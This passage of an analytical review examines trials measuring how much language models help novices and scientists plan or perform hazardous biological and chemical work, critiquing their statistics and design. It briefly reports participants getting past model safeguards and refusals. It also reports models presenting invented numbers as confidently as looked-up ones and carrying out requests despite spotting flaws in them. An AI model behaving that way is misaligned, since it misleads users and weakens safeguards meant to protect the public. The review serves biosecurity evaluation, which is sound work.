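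The studies also differ in how quickly people learn whether the AI was right. A support agent often finds out within minutes whether a suggestion worked, and a programmer can run the code. The consultants had no such feedback on the problem that GPT-4 got wrong. Their result is probably the better guide to attacks in which mistakes stay hidden until the end, at least for the steps where the model errs. The programming studies are closer to cyberattacks, where many steps succeed or fail immediately.

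## Planning and knowledge trials with novices

Desk trials with novices test whether a model helps untrained people with the thinking part of a hazardous project. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported an early trial in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. The plans made with a model were not significantly more viable (p = 0.64), and RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it provides almost no evidence about later models.

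### Answering hard biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain of any novice trial. Participants worked only on a computer ("in silico") and did no laboratory work. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave eight sets of tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. People in the model condition could choose from several systems, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. People in the control condition could use the internet but had to avoid the AI answers in search results.

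The success rate was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, which is about 3.4 times as high and a gain of 12 percentage points. The paper's summary, which describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is reporting a ratio of odds.

The marking was harsh, which weakens the objection in *Novice Uplift?*, a personal blog post drafted with AI help, that 17% is still a poor score. In several of the sets, an answer counted only if it picked out every correct statement from a list and no wrong ones. Experts with internet access did badly too, and novices with models beat them on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% without models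 and 41% with them, while experts scored 31%. The experts stayed ahead in molecular biology, with 33% against 25% for novices with models.

The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model or ask a colleague, while novices had up to 90 minutes on those three tests. Scale Labs went too far when it told the public that a few hours with a model can sometimes come close to replacing years of biology training. Answering a question is a much smaller achievement than knowing the subject. One participant who had used a model wrote that it felt more like finding answers than learning the underlying principles.

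Only ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered the questions in six of the eight sets. They switched between working with and without models between tasks, which controls for differences in ability but doesn't make ten people representative of novices. One of them mentioned past laboratory work. Some participants in the study had tested language models before, so they were beginners in biology but not with AI. A person new to both would probably gain less.

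The other 47 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task. Models helped most on one coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with them and 0.17 without. About 15 people attempted it, and the averages match 7 of 9 people succeeding with models and 1 of 6 without. On another coding task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

The study allowed up to 13 hours for only one task, a virology design problem in six parts. It was the only task where models gave no measurable help. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that chance could explain. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the method at the start, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model. This task was the closest in the study to a whole project, so it would have been useful to test people without the paper too. The result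 suggests that models help novices partly by finding the right source, and that novices who already have it may gain little.

### What the novices added to the models

Novices gained a great deal from the models, but the models often did better alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of general biology research questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. The synergy ratio, which is the pair's score divided by the score of the better partner working alone, is about 0.5 on the first test and 0.7 on the second.

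Part of this loss comes from comparing people with the best model, because participants with several models to choose from could not know which was best for a given question. On the human pathogens test, novices with models scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%, so the novices did about as well as if they had picked a model at random and copied its answer.

On one set, Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions, but the evidence is thin. The set had 18 questions, so 28% means five right answers, and one fewer would have nearly erased the lead. A few participants had also found the full questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers early. Novices with models also beat the average model on the long virology task, but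 two of the four models refused most or all of it and scored zero for each refusal.

So on most of these tasks, the operator mainly lost some of the model's performance in the handover. About 81% of people with models asked for a direct answer at some point, 83% said they checked what the model told them, and 52% were unsure which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which fits the earlier finding that a person usually makes the result worse when the AI is the stronger partner. But deferring helps only where the model is more reliable than the person.

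The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with a model and about 35% without one. Someone acting on such answers would often start practical work on a mistaken basis and see no reason to check.

For question answering, tests of the model alone give adequate warning of what a person and model can do together, and even overstate it somewhat. That counts against the idea that a person supplies what the model lacks, but only for tasks of this kind. A model can answer a multiple-choice question on its own. The task doesn't involve managing a long project or working by hand, so an operator who is good at those things has no chance to use those skills.

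Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. *Novice Uplift?* replies that most of the tasks were too harmless to set off a refusal. This is fair for some sets of tasks, but less so for the set about dangerous human pathogens. A bigger problem is that the researchers had an AI system label participants' written notes, and counted everyone whose notes contained no complaint towards the 89.6%. The same system labelled 22% of control participants as having been refused by a model, although they had no model to use.

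### Writing whole attack plans

A good answer to one question may add little to a plan with many parts. Gupta and colleagues, in the Amazon and Nemesys Insights study described earlier, asked participants for whole plans. In each of the four weapons domains, they divided participants into three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group wrote a plan with the model, one wrote a plan with internet search, and one wrote a plan with internet search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

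This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with the model and those written without it. Revisionist uplift is the change in the third group's plans from the first day to the second. At least two technical experts and two experts in terrorism or security scored each plan, and another expert joined when the scores were far apart. The technical experts marked every stage of a plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Both kinds of expert also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

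The study calls uplift material only if at least one of these scores passes two tests in both comparisons:

- The improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of scores tested.
- The improvement is at least 10% of the scale, such as 10 percentage points on an estimate that runs from 0 to 100%.

The third group had four extra hours on the second day, and no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist gain could come from the extra time. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to require both comparisons.

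Only the radiological domain met the rule, and an appendix describes it as slightly above the threshold. Its improvement was clearest in the technical content of plans written from scratch. Chemical plans improved on some operational points when people revised them with the model, but their technical scores did not rise enough to count. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one could have been misleading.

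The chemical result shows that the quality of the advice may matter little. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better about as often in the chemical domain as in the radiological one, yet the chemical plans did not improve enough to meet the rule. Perhaps the control group found equally good material by searching, or perhaps participants received good advice but didn't use it in their plans. The study can't separate these explanations. In the biological domain, only 19% of the ratings reached expert level.

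However, the rule can miss changes that matter. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. Even if the plans written without it had no chance, the improvement would be 7 points, so biology could not have met the 10-point requirement on that estimate. A model could triple a small chance of success and still fail the test. The biological plans could still have qualified on other scores, such as accuracy, so the negative finding is some evidence. But it means only that the study found no uplift large enough to meet its rule, not that there was none.

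The study separately tests whether plans made with the model are reliable enough to be dangerous. It compares the experts' estimates with the share of past plots that reached the same point. In the radiological domain, the experts' average was 23%, well above the historical 7% (3 of 42 plots). In the chemical domain, it was 11%, far below the historical 55%. Passing the test therefore depends heavily on how often past plots got that far. Because the test includes no plans from the control group, it can't show what the model added.

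All of these results come from the model before Amazon added its safeguards. Amazon then trained the model on examples of the kind of misuse the study had identified and updated its content filter. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model of that generation could add than of what the public could get from it.

In biology, Zhang and colleagues found a large gain, while Gupta and colleagues found none that met their rule. The two studies used different models and different people, and the Amazon participants had all passed a relevant college course. But both results could have occurred even with the same model and the same people. If a plan has several weak stages, a much better answer at one of them barely changes the chance that the whole plan works, as in the worked example with invented numbers.

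### A small trial with one high score

Reflection, a company that publishes models for anyone to download and run, tested total beginners more directly. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no science background and no education beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan concerning a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. Ten had an early version of Beam and ten had Kimi K3, another openly available model. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria and gave some extra credit for how far a plan got through the required stages in order.

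The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection warns that the sample is small, that the difference between the groups is not statistically significant and that a single participant can change an average a great deal. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this conclusion because it compared one model with another and had no group without a model, so it did not measure uplift. The comparison may be what a company needs when deciding whether its release would make things worse.

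The high score also deserves more attention than an outlier usually gets, because the average describes the typical beginner, while the risk may come from the occasional person who does unusually well. One of the ten participants did so here, but with a group this small, the true share among similar people could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Reflection could learn more by asking that participant how they worked and testing whether they could do it again than by adding another ten people.

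The trial also tests whether a model's benchmark scores predict what novices can do with it. Beam and Kimi K3 scored 61% and 60% on the 2026 version of the human pathogens test, about twice as high as the experts who had tried it. Yet almost none of the participants without a science background used the models to produce a plan that earned any marks. Refusals may explain some of this, especially with Beam, which refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test. But Kimi K3 refused at most 36%, and most of its users also scored zero. Five hours may not have been enough, or the beginners may not have known which parts a plan needs and so never asked about them. Low scores in such a short trial are weak evidence of what someone could do with months to spend.

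### What marks on paper leave out

Nobody in these trials carried out a plan. Gupta and colleagues call this their most basic limitation and accept that expert estimates of success are projections. An expert reading a plan can miss the same hidden fault that its writer missed. The experts also had to score each stage as if all the earlier stages had worked, so a plan could earn high scores for later stages it would never reach. Their estimates for the whole plan avoid this problem, but nobody can check them against an outcome.

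Graders may also reward good writing. In the study of consultants described earlier, graders found AI users' answers more coherent even though those answers were more often wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that people with models wrote about 38 more words per response. Hiding the group labels from the experts, as Amazon did, does not hide a model's style. If style affects the scores, it will usually make uplift look larger than it is. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but they test only one small step at a time.

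Paper trials can also understate how much a model helps. A person doing real work would see something fail, describe it to the model and ask what to try next, and current models do well on tests of troubleshooting. Participants in a paper trial never carry out their plans, so they have no failures to troubleshoot. Participants paid by the hour may also give up sooner than someone with a strong purpose.

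Better answers need not lead to better practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, found no gain on its main measure. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from that trial and the one by Zhang and colleagues that knowledge barriers are falling faster than physical ones. It also describes a case that neither trial tested, in which a novice designs the work with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice's lack of bench skill would then matter much less. Trained staff might recognise what they were being asked to make, but they might also correct the novice's mistakes without realising what the work was for.

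Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill because, in their view, such people can already plan or carry out an attack without a model. This overlooks capable operators who lack one piece of expertise. A model may raise their chance of success by more percentage points than it raises a beginner's, and a trial limited to beginners would not detect that.

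## Planning and knowledge trials with trained scientists

Someone with a doctorate in biology has usually run long projects, worked in a lab and seen experiments fail, but knows only a small part of the subject well. If a model can supply the specialist knowledge they lack, the two together should be able to complete tasks that neither could alone. Trials with trained scientists are therefore the most direct test of this claim, although the main ones so far have tested only written work.

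Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect, based on reasoning rather than measurement, that the help depends on how close the task is to the user's own field. Scientists from a neighbouring field may use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This requires the model to know things the scientist doesn't, and test results suggest that it does. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model scored 56% on the virology troubleshooting test described earlier, compared with 22% for experts.

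### GPT-4 and the dispute over significance

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the largest of these trials, which is also one of the oldest. It included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Graders marked the answers out of ten without knowing which group they came from. Each task concerned a different agent so that nobody would learn a whole route, but this meant the study couldn't measure whether anyone could complete every stage for a single agent.

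GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". The larger gain for experts fits the idea that people need some knowledge to use a model well, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered hazardous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The gain in completeness may also come partly from style, because a model writes long, detailed answers while people using a search engine don't always write down everything they find.

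None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance results when researchers run many tests. With ten tests, for example, each result has to reach the 0.5% level instead of the usual 5%. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that the study had one main question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and so needed no correction. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, but it doesn't specify whether it means the experts, the students or both.

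Marcus is probably right about the correction, but his other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compares this to five coin tosses all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to lead on all five. He also cites one task where 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 did without it. If the model made no difference, at least four of those five people would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

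GPT-4 probably helped experts slightly with written work, and the study is poor evidence that it didn't. Marcus recommends repeating the study with more experts and a single test chosen in advance, which would be more useful than arguing further over the old data.

### Writing a difficult virology protocol

Anthropic has since published several expert trials in the system cards for its new models. Other developers were slower to run trials with people. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a Future of Life Institute table covering seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that those with its Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with the internet alone, and it treated the result as evidence about non-experts. Amazon and Reflection later published trials,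 but with novices.

In its later virology trials, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus that is difficult even for experts to make. The method was already in the scientific literature, so the task tested whether people could find specialist knowledge and put it together correctly. Each person had 16 working hours. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail.

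| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average fatal mistakes, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Scientists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Scientists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

A control group of six people had only the internet, and the earlier trial of Opus 4.5 had its own control group of 11. Scientists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six controls, but nobody wrote a complete one, and the best contained two fatal mistakes. Opus 4.6 looks worse here than the older Opus 4.5. This could be due to chance, because the groups are small, or to the schedule, because the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the later groups had three.

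The last row matters most for the claim about pairs. Every run of the model alone scored at least as well as the median scientist who had the model's help. Vaccaro and colleagues' synergy ratio would therefore be about 1 or lower, and testing the model alone would have been enough to indicate what the average pair could do. Roughly two of the 12 scientists beat all five runs, so a few people may have added something. But even if the scientists and the solo runs were equally good, scientists would produce both of the top two of the 17 protocols about half the time by chance.

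As in the trials with novices, though, the task gave people no chance to use practical skill. A protocol with four fatal mistakes fails just as surely as one with seven if it is followed exactly as written, so having fewer mistakes helps only if someone can find and correct the rest. To use invented numbers, a skilled scientist with a 70% chance of finding and fixing each mistake would fully correct a protocol with seven mistakes about 8% of the time and one with four about 24% of the time. A novice with a 20% chance for each mistake would almost never fully correct either. A better but still faulty protocol could therefore help a trained scientist much more than a novice, and the trial did not measure this.

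### Can a model replace a specialist?

Anthropic also gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Outside experts graded the plans and judged that none was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning the premise. They found the results similar to those with earlier models. Anthropic reports no control group for this trial.

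In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists tried to develop attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several specialists said the model helped most where the user knew least. This is what we would expect if the claim were true, but one specialist warned that people may simply be worse at recognising errors outside their own field.

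The specialists usually arrived at a largely feasible scenario, while the ten biologists without that background did not. This is a problem for the claim because someone had to choose between the model's good and bad ideas, and a doctorate in biology was not enough for that. The specialists could do it, but Anthropic assumes they could find a credible route without the model.

Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5, published in June 2026, give the claim more support. In a defensive exercise, six biologists each worked with a person skilled in using language models, and each pair designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams on both scientific quality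 and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic concludes that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That's plausible, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The figure of 72.5 days is an estimate, because no team did the work unaided. The people skilled in using models may also have helped by reducing handover loss, so a biologist working alone might get less from the same model.

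Another trial came even closer to the pairing that the claim describes. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, planned a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. Those gaps are better evidence than the teams' own reports of uplift, because the programmers in METR's study were badly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

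In chemistry, seven people with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but publishes no scores for either group. The participants thought the model had compensated for expertise they lacked. Their plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physical assumptions and on increases in scale that the model could not work out. Across its chemical tests, Anthropic found that people with more scientific expertise got more out of the model.

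These trials are part of the evidence behind Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel biological weapon and materially improve the team's chance of success. Anthropic relies most on the crop exercise, on experts' reports that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant, and on a test in which the model, working alone, predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly.

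Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce specialists such a project needs. The model rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic about its plans and sometimes carried out a request even after identifying a flaw in it. It also presented invented numbers with the same confidence as those it had looked up, so users had to work them out again to tell which were invented. Anthropic has since reached similar overall judgments about Opus 5 and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1.

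The evidence supports the claim better for a capable team with a narrow gap in its knowledge than for a lone scientist from another field. A team is more likely to include someone who can check the model's work. But no trial compared expert teams that had the model with similar teams that didn't, so the size of the gain is a matter of judgment.

### Small groups and private marking

Developers ran all of these trials on their own models. A company has reason to prefer a result that allows a release, although Anthropic's statement about well-resourced actors shows that it doesn't always report reassuring ones. Outsiders do some checking. The consulting firm Deloitte ran one of the expert panels for Mythos 5, and Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 to American and British government institutes for separate tests before its release.

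However, outsiders cannot check the marking in detail, because developers keep the tasks and marking schemes private. They have good reason to, since the material contains hazardous information, but readers have to trust that each "fatal" mistake really would be fatal. Developers could publish each participant's scores without the answers. Independent specialists could also examine the full marking scheme under the same security rules as the graders.

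The small groups are harder to fix, because few suitable experts exist and their time is expensive. Experts also differ widely, so in a group of six or ten, one unusually good virologist can change the average as much as the model does.

A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Everyone does two tasks of similar difficulty, one with the model and one without it. Suppose scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both conditions, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks. With $N$ people split into two equal groups, the estimated effect of the model has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$. With $M$ people who each do both tasks, the variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/M$. The two designs are equally precise when

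$$M = \frac{N(1-\rho)}{2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.6, a crossover trial with 20 experts is as precise as a trial with 100 experts split into separate groups. METR's first trial with programmers also compared people with themselves, which is partly why 16 programmers were enough to detect a slowdown. Smaller trials also suit biology because they expose fewer people to hazardous information, which is partly why OpenAI limited the size of its study.

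In this design, an expert who uses the model first may learn something that helps with the later task, so half the participants should start without it. Researchers should also randomly assign which task each person does with the model, in case one task is harder. Even then, 20 volunteers may not resemble the scientists who matter most for the risk.

### The missing test at the bench

No one appears to have published a controlled trial of trained scientists doing laboratory work with and without a general-purpose language model. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the claim, because the laboratory is where the person can do something the model cannot. The randomised laboratory study that Chan and colleagues describe tested novices.

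The written trials could understate or overstate how much the model helps experts. They don't test troubleshooting with the model, and a scientist in the lab may be able to start with a faulty protocol and fix it that way. But the model's confident mistakes and its tendency to overcomplicate designs could also waste months of that scientist's time and scarce materials.

Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers successfully edited genes with the help of CRISPR-GPT, a system that uses a language model to plan experiments and write protocols. This shows that such a pairing can work in the lab, but not how much the system added to what those researchers could already do. A trial could measure this by having scientists from a neighbouring field use an unfamiliar technique on a harmless organism, with and without a model, and recording how many attempts they need and which mistakes they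 catch.

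## Laboratory trials: does advice turn into physical skill?

Models can now produce good written answers, but these may not lead to good laboratory work. A beginner told to keep cells healthy, for example, may not know what unhealthy cells look like under a microscope. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that in biology an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge.

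Some tacit knowledge is harder to pass on than the rest. People acquire bodily skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette, only through practice. Other tacit knowledge is detail that people could write down but rarely do, such as the quirks of a particular machine. A model may be able to supply some of this detail from manuals and forums, and it can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. Researchers therefore have to test at the bench whether a novice with a model can do the physical work.

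### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest such test made public by early 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reported the results in February 2026. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block hazardous requests.

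Participants attempted five harmless tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot multiply by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but knew only the goal of each task. They had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

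The success rates come from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and from the paper itself.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
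| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Four people with models and five without them succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main measure. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

Models probably did help people grow cells. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (p = 0.025). The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only improvement, and the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

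People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the group without models reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. But the pattern appeared in all four tasks, and a statistical analysis estimated the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

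Because so few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the results were in, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but a modest benefit fits the data better than either no effect or a large one. In the desk trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices' success rate was about 3.4 times as high with models. Both trials used models of the same generation, so the gain in the lab was probably smaller because of differences in the work more than differences in the models.

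### What nine finishers can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. With numbers this small, two more finishers in the model group would have put that group ahead.

Based on pilot work, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, far more than did. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

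The absolute gain is easier to estimate than the ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The trial therefore doesn't show whether these models doubled a novice's small chance of finishing, but it's good evidence that they didn't raise it by 15 or 20 points in eight weeks.

Most forecasters had expected a gain of about that size. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to start,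 although with only 17 virologists the difference could be due to chance.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% finished with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled their original estimate. They evidently thought a novice would need much besides laboratory skill to cause an outbreak.

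The result is reassuring about what these models added but less so about novices in general, because about one in 15 people completed all three core tasks with only the internet and a well-stocked laboratory.

People who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have managed both. At least 6.6% and 5.2% did, since those were the shares who finished the core tasks, which included both. Multiplying the average success rates would therefore have understated how many people finish, as in the earlier example of a mostly unskilled group with a few talented members.

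In the trial, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of growing the cells successfully. Access to models was associated with a similar increase, about 1.8 times the odds. The researchers found no sign that people who reasoned better benefited more from the models, but they could check this only for growing cells, and their sample was too small to rule it out.

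### The advice, the asking or the hands?

More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that requires clean technique and an eye for whether cells look healthy. People usually learn these skills from a mentor, so growing cells should have been one of the hardest tasks if tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle. Models also seemed to help most with this task. Participants could get clear step-by-step instructions from the models, see within days whether their cells were alive, and try again if they weren't.

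Assembling DNA went much worse, often because the advice was wrong. Participants had to work out which DNA fragments and materials to use, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

The models' errors probably had a large effect on the main result. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the 14 people with models who produced it had completed two of the three core tasks. Ten of them never succeeded at the third, assembling DNA, where the models' advice was poor. In the internet group, four of the nine who produced the virus never assembled DNA. If correct advice had enabled all ten people in the model group to succeed, 18% of that group would have finished instead of 5.2%.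 That is an upper limit, because some might have failed or run out of time anyway.

The way people used the models may also have held them back. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. The 40% figure may be too high because it leaves out Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the use. It is also unclear whether more use would have helped, since people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to grow the cells. Perhaps extra questions made little difference, or people asked more when they were struggling.

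Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how someone holds a flask or how fast they pour, which is hard to put into words. The internet group had those videos too, so the models could give the other group an advantage only by providing help that the videos did not.

Participants who used the models thought the models were less helpful by week eight than they had in week two. Over the same period, the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. The programmers in METR's first trial, by contrast, still believed at the end that AI had made them faster. People may judge a model's help more accurately when they can see their work fail, as when their cells die.

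Manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than many people expected, at least for growing cells. Beginners struggled to assemble DNA partly because the advice was wrong and partly because they couldn't get better advice or recognise the errors. The trial doesn't show why so few people produced the virus. Some of the difficulty would remain even if no novices were involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cites a study of AI systems that designed, ran and analysed experiments. Being good at answering questions about the field did not reliably make these systems good at laboratory work.

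### Ten people at Los Alamos

The *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* pilot was much smaller. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. The work took about three days, and each person could try twice. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

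On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had completed it. But a laboratory test detected the protein in samples from only three people with the model and two without. These numbers are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what either group could do without that help.

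The researchers' observations of the volunteers are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It sometimes told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found the video and voice distracting and ended up relying on written instructions. The researchers then switched to o1, which seemed to solve the red-button problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

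Experienced laboratory workers would know at once that the button didn't exist, but they might also need less help with the machine. For a novice, this kind of mistake can stop the work. The researchers suggest that developers could add safeguards at the point where a person uses a model to help operate a machine, for example by having models refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. That would also hinder students and hospital technicians, and it would do little against someone who can find a manual or a video.

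The researchers conclude that studies like theirs should aim for rich description instead of statistical significance. That approach suits finding out how people go wrong, but description alone can't show how much a model raises the chance of success. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift stands out. But such a task can be so hard that almost nobody finishes it with a model either, as Active Site's trial shows. The researchers also suggest letting people attempt each segment of the work even after failing an earlier one, which avoids this problem.

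### A person as the model's eyes and hands

A model can also direct the work itself, with a person supplying only what it needs from the physical world.

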